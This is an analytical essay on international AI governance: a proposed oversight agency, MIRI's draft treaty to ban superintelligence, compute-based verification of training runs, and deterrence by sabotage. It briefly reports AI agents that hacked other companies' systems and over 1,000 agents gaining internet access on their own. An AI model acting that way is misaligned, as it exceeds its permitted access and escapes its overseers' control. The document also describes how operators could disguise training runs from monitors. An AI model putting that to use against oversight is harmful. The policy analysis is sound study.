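Governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the United States and the Soviet Union had found a shared interest in preventing more countries from becoming nuclear powers. The Soviet Union especially feared a German bomb. In August 1967 the two submitted identical drafts, and most other countries then had to decide whether to accept a deal that was largely settled.

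The nuclear powers exempted themselves from compulsory inspection. If the United States and China did the same in an AI treaty, the agency would inspect every country except those with the most dangerous models. Both countries might still value stopping the spread of AI. But the accidents of 2026 came from leading developers, so an agency meant to prevent accidents would have to inspect the laboratories that a nuclear-style treaty would exempt.

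Stafford and Trager, whose work Maas and Villalobos describe, explain why weaker states might accept such a bargain. A country with no hope of catching up gains by giving up the race in exchange for a share of the technology. This "hopeless laggard" reasoning could apply to most of the world, but not to China, whose models are only months behind. Beijing would have to agree for other reasons, such as fear of losing control of its own systems, and Washington would have to share that fear.

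Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. He has a point about models that are already public. But developers usually keep the weights of the newest models on their own servers, so an agency could at least require them to protect those weights better against theft and test the models before the weights are published. If that delayed the spread of a dangerous ability by a year, software companies would have that time to fix the software it could be used to attack.

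*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) emphasises continuous contact among countries, developers and professional bodies more than a new agency. This is easier to arrange than an agency and can adapt quickly. But it leaves each company free to ignore the others, as several ignored the promises they made in Seoul.

### Who would control the agency

An agency strong enough to stop a dangerous project would hold a great deal of power, and so would anyone who captured it. Howard, cited in the Maas and Villalobos review, argues that central control over frontier AI would mainly benefit the leading companies and criminals willing to steal their models. Ordinary researchers and smaller firms would lose access, and governments could use their control of a basic technology against their own citizens.

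Companies would be well placed to influence such a body, because they employ many of the experts it would need and know their own systems better than any inspector would. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, by two people involved in the UN's earlier AI advisory body, accepts that companies should be heard but says they "should not set the terms on which humanity is governed". It mentions Altman's account of joining the G7 leaders' meeting in Évian.

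States abuse international bodies as well. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had placed spies among the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, which gave every later government under suspicion an excuse to refuse inspections. Trager and colleagues warn that states would try to use AI monitoring to obtain a rival laboratory's technology. Governments can also misuse international standards at home. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law, justified partly by FATF's recommendations, that let its interior minister suspend civil society staff facing terrorism charges.

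These dangers are real, but power over AI is already concentrated. The Elders point out that a few mostly private companies in two countries are shaping the technology with little oversight. The useful comparison is between the power an agency would add and the power it would check. By that measure, Miotti's single laboratory is by far the riskiest design, because whoever controlled it would control the technology itself. An organisation that only certifies national regulators could do much less harm if captured, since it would have no models to steal and each government would still run its own oversight.

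Trager and colleagues would divide seats on the board among countries with frontier developers, other countries, technical experts and civil society. An agency that depended on voluntary payments from AI companies would be reluctant to offend them. Compulsory contributions from states would be safer, but could stop if a large member fell out with the agency. Separating the staff who write standards from those who judge compliance would also make capture harder, because a company would have to influence both groups.

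### How long it would take

Fifty-one years passed between the Baruch Plan and the Additional Protocol, and Maas and Villalobos cite critics who doubt that AI governance can wait for an agency to grow this slowly. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) warns against haste, because a badly designed central body may be harder to repair than a collection of smaller ones. A central body can have more political weight and spare poorer countries from following dozens of separate meetings, but it can also be slow and brittle.

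But most of the nuclear delay was political. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, an IAEA committee wrote the standard safeguards agreement in less than a year. Diplomats had the technical knowledge and a treaty that specified what to check. AI negotiators have neither yet, although the safety institutes have started working on the measurements.

Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, before settling the standards. None of the four AI summits gave governments that task. FATF's history suggests a small group of rich countries could agree on a structure quickly if their leaders wanted to, and other countries would then join to protect their trade. The G20, where Britain plans to seek global standards in 2027, includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would have the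 market power that FATF had. The US government would first have to drop its opposition to new global structures.

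## Draft treaties to stop superintelligence, and how they would be verified

Most plans for an AI agency assume that companies will keep building more capable models under supervision. Some researchers and campaigners instead want governments to ban superintelligence before anyone builds it. Such a ban would need stricter checks than other AI agreements, because one undetected violation could defeat its purpose.

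### A treaty in fifteen articles

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In November 2025, four of its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which includes a commentary on each article. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will reach that level, so the treaty limits computing power, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

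A new training run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training.

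Scher and colleagues would have inspectors track AI chips much as nuclear inspectors track plutonium. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, mainly to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Member countries could buy chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members, which would give other countries a reason to join.

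The draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, makes it possible across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think a limit on computing power would soon fail without the restrictions.

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty, and either country could veto any decision. In an emergency, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. No parliament would have to ratify such changes, so the treaty would be much easier to update than most arms treaties.

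The vetoes weaken the inspections. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours, but only if the whole council agreed. The United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country can block an inspection only if three quarters of the Executive Council sides with it. Scher and colleagues rely more on permanent inspectors at declared sites and on American and Chinese intelligence.

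If sanctions and other pressure failed, a member could take "Protective Actions" against any state that was trying to build superintelligence. It could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was proportionate. A state could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and would remain a possible target. North Korea, by contrast, kept its nuclear facilities when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These terms might restrain a smaller power, but it is hard to see who could impose them on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention that each country could install switches to permanently shut off the other's clusters, but they leave this remedy out of the draft treaty.

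### The campaign and the American bill

Andrea Miotti, who designed the MAGIC laboratory, also runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June, Miotti (2026) calls for the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement abroad. Members would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation, and he does not mention military strikes.

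The campaign has support from both the left and the right. An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories Yoshua Bengio, Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump. Miotti adds that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of extinction and called for binding limits.

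Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It has not become law. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

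The bill's definition is much broader than MIRI's. It covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could plausibly apply that to models already on sale. China would be unlikely to accept this definition in a treaty, because it would outlaw commercial products along with the systems both countries have reason to fear. According to a November article in Reason, Casar has since made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban that would cover only AI that builds better AI.

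The MIRI draft and the open letter both came before the break-ins of summer 2026, so this campaign, like the one on autonomous weapons, began with fear of future capability. The break-ins then helped move the idea into Congress. The bill's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites recent cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AI hacked other companies' systems. It adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had gained internet access on their own.

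### Checking a limit on training

Yonadav Shavit worked out the basic verification method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Chips would record a fingerprint of the model's weights at intervals during training. The developer would keep a record of its code and data, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same weights. They would only need to examine a random sample of chips. If a tenth of a country's chips had been used in a forbidden run, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. Inspectors can draw a random sample only if they know where all the chips are, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory.

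*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one layer fails, another may still catch the violation, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the hardware. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford argued in the same month that an AI agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can check it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that employees of several AI companies had asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

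The largest data centres are easy to find. They use as much power as a small city, and Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips, and that locating the large ones would take days or weeks. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres. But many chips are already missing from official records. Smugglers may have brought roughly 140,000 into China in 2024, enough to fill more than 8,000 clusters of 16.

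Once a government has declared a site, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register, seal the racks and install cameras. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds visits to chip factories, where inspectors could take samples midway through production to check for required security features. Most of this needs no new technology, but it would take many trained inspectors, and armed forces would resist letting them in. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but a government planning a forbidden training run would probably carry it out at one of those sites.

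Establishing what a chip has computed is much harder. Inspectors could already check some of the declared work by rerunning it. They could also require slow network cables, which would hinder training a model more than running one, because with the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data during training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, blurs this difference because the model spends much of its training producing answers.

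Chips that securely report their own work would be a better solution. Scher and colleagues rely on 2024 estimates by Onni Aarne and two co-authors, published by the Center for a New American Security. Less secure versions might take only months to develop, but versions that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years. Adding the technology to existing chips might take another year or two, provided that inspectors were already tracking those chips. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Until the technology is ready, they would keep inspectors at the sites or have the chips switched off.

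Meters outside a data center can measure its power use, heat and network traffic, which show how busy it is. A large training run often makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, but an operator could disguise this pattern by running useless calculations, so unusual readings are mainly a reason to look more closely. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar checks in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors outside certain missile plants could weigh large vehicles that left and sometimes X-ray them.

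The last layer of verification is people who report violations, and it needs political decisions more than research. Scher and colleagues would void confidentiality agreements that stop staff from reporting violations and offer whistleblowers asylum. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If a secret project employed 150 people and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did. Harsh punishment for informers might cut each person's chance to 0.1%, which would lower the overall chance to 14%. A project that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would have fewer potential informers.

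### How long a limit on computing power would last

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so sixteen of them running at 40% of capacity would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, assuming 50% use and a lower-precision number format that doubles the chip's speed. Either way, a small undeclared cluster would be an impractical way to break the ban. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s is a much greater danger. At 40% use, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and inspectors might fail to find a site of that size.

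Better algorithms would gradually make small clusters dangerous too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that would take 10^24 FLOP to train today, assuming 16 H100s at 40% utilization.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Training time on 16 H100s |
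|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the requirement drops below 10^22, and a developer could train the model without telling anyone. To keep pace, the treaty's council would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, at which point it would be regulating home computers. If the research ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the requirement would take more than 17 years to fall below 10^22. How long the treaty remains effective therefore depends mostly on the research ban, its least enforceable article, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can monitor research.

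The threefold rate is a past average, and progress may have been faster in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, contains data on how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers call this measure pretraining loss, and it falls as the predictions improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

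The curve alone does not distinguish better algorithms from larger training runs. One critic of METR's analysis, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the jump might be largely a one-off, but two years of research arriving together would still leave a compute threshold out of date. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices do not show the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

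Pachocki thinks developers could set shared limits on loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would catch efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

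The MIRI draft avoids that problem because it counts reinforcement learning as training. A treaty could combine the two measures, but loss would be hard to inspect. Inspectors would need to test every developer's model on text it had never seen, and a developer could deliberately make its model predict that text badly.

Recent progress has also undermined the draft's reason for concentrating on training. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that existing models could do much to advance AI research on their own. They warned that if models became able to, inspectors would have to control how people run them, which is far more intrusive. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic suggests that models have already become able to. Under the draft, companies could keep running the models of 2026, and those models could do some of the forbidden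 research on permitted chips.

### For and against a ban

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The case for a treaty banning it does not require that much pessimism. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since regulators take strict measures against nuclear risks that are hundreds of times less likely. They add that a company or country that stopped alone would be overtaken, and that each year of delay makes monitoring harder.

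The 10% is a judgement, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Supporters of a ban can rightly reply that even a 1% chance of extinction would justify considerable sacrifices. Whether a ban would lower the risk enough to justify those sacrifices depends on whether governments could enforce it.

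Stopping superintelligence could mean giving up large benefits. Daniel Castro, the president of a technology think tank, called the American bill "a profound mistake" in an ITIF statement (2026), because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries and raise productivity. The best reply is that the MIRI draft would reduce this loss by keeping existing models in use and allowing specialised systems, with exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. But general-purpose models would stop improving, possibly for decades, and nobody can say which discoveries better ones would have led to.

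Others fear that governments would abuse the powers they need to enforce a treaty. Under the draft, officials would monitor where AI researchers work and decide which ideas they may publish or teach. Scher and colleagues accept that this could help authoritarian governments, but they consider it the smaller danger because they think a superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Their comparison assumes that the company could control the superintelligence, but the main argument for the treaty is that nobody could.

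The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than Miotti suggests. He observes that doubters also dismissed nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Israel acquired the bomb shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired it afterwards. The treaty was useful despite these failures, but a ban on superintelligence would have to work every time if its supporters are right about the danger.

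Even an imperfect ban might delay superintelligence. A secret project would have fewer chips and staff than today's companies and would probably progress more slowly, giving others more time to discover it or to learn how to control superintelligent systems. This is the strongest answer to the objection that a ban is unenforceable, though it supports a delay of some years better than a halt of several decades.

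The more immediate obstacle is political. In June, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement, and Scher and colleagues agree that governments lack the will to adopt the one they propose. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure lines between American and Chinese officials. Later, each government would tell the other about major training runs in advance, and then they would negotiate limits. The notification channel that the two countries agreed on in September would fit an early stage.

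Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a less drastic plan, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over a decade or so instead of a single year. States would have less reason to cheat, because their own companies would keep making progress. But inspectors would have a harder job, because they would have to judge whether each new model was safe enough to allow the next step, while under a ban they would mainly look for large training runs.

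### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an alternative that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if a state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then attack its power supply or computers, and finally bomb its data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. The three call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

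The main advantage of threatening to destroy a rival's data centres is that it works without trust. Governments already spy on one another's laboratories, data centres are large and fragile, and a threat doesn't need parliamentary ratification. A government that refused inspections would still have to consider how easily a rival could destroy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but here a state would have to attack first, based on uncertain intelligence about software. The acceleration in OpenAI's loss began in February 2026, but outsiders did not see the data until November. A state with similarly poor information might attack a routine upgrade, or notice a real bid for dominance only after it had succeeded. Destroying a data centre would not destroy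 copies of the model stored elsewhere. Sabotage can also drive a project underground. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons work and hid it from inspectors.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that deterrence does not need perfect information. Uncertainty about what would provoke a rival to attack might make a government more careful, and even a successful project would lose months if an attack destroyed its chips. This is plausible for a state with a comfortable lead, but a state that believed superintelligence was only weeks away might decide to hurry.

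The MIRI draft treaty would, as a last resort, legalise much the same attacks as a policy of sabotage. Its precedents include American sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. But under the treaty, inspectors would already be inside the declared data centres, and an accused government would have five days to explain itself before the dispute went further. Such inspections would also benefit states that prefer to rely on sabotage, because those states would be less likely to bomb a data centre that was only running old models.
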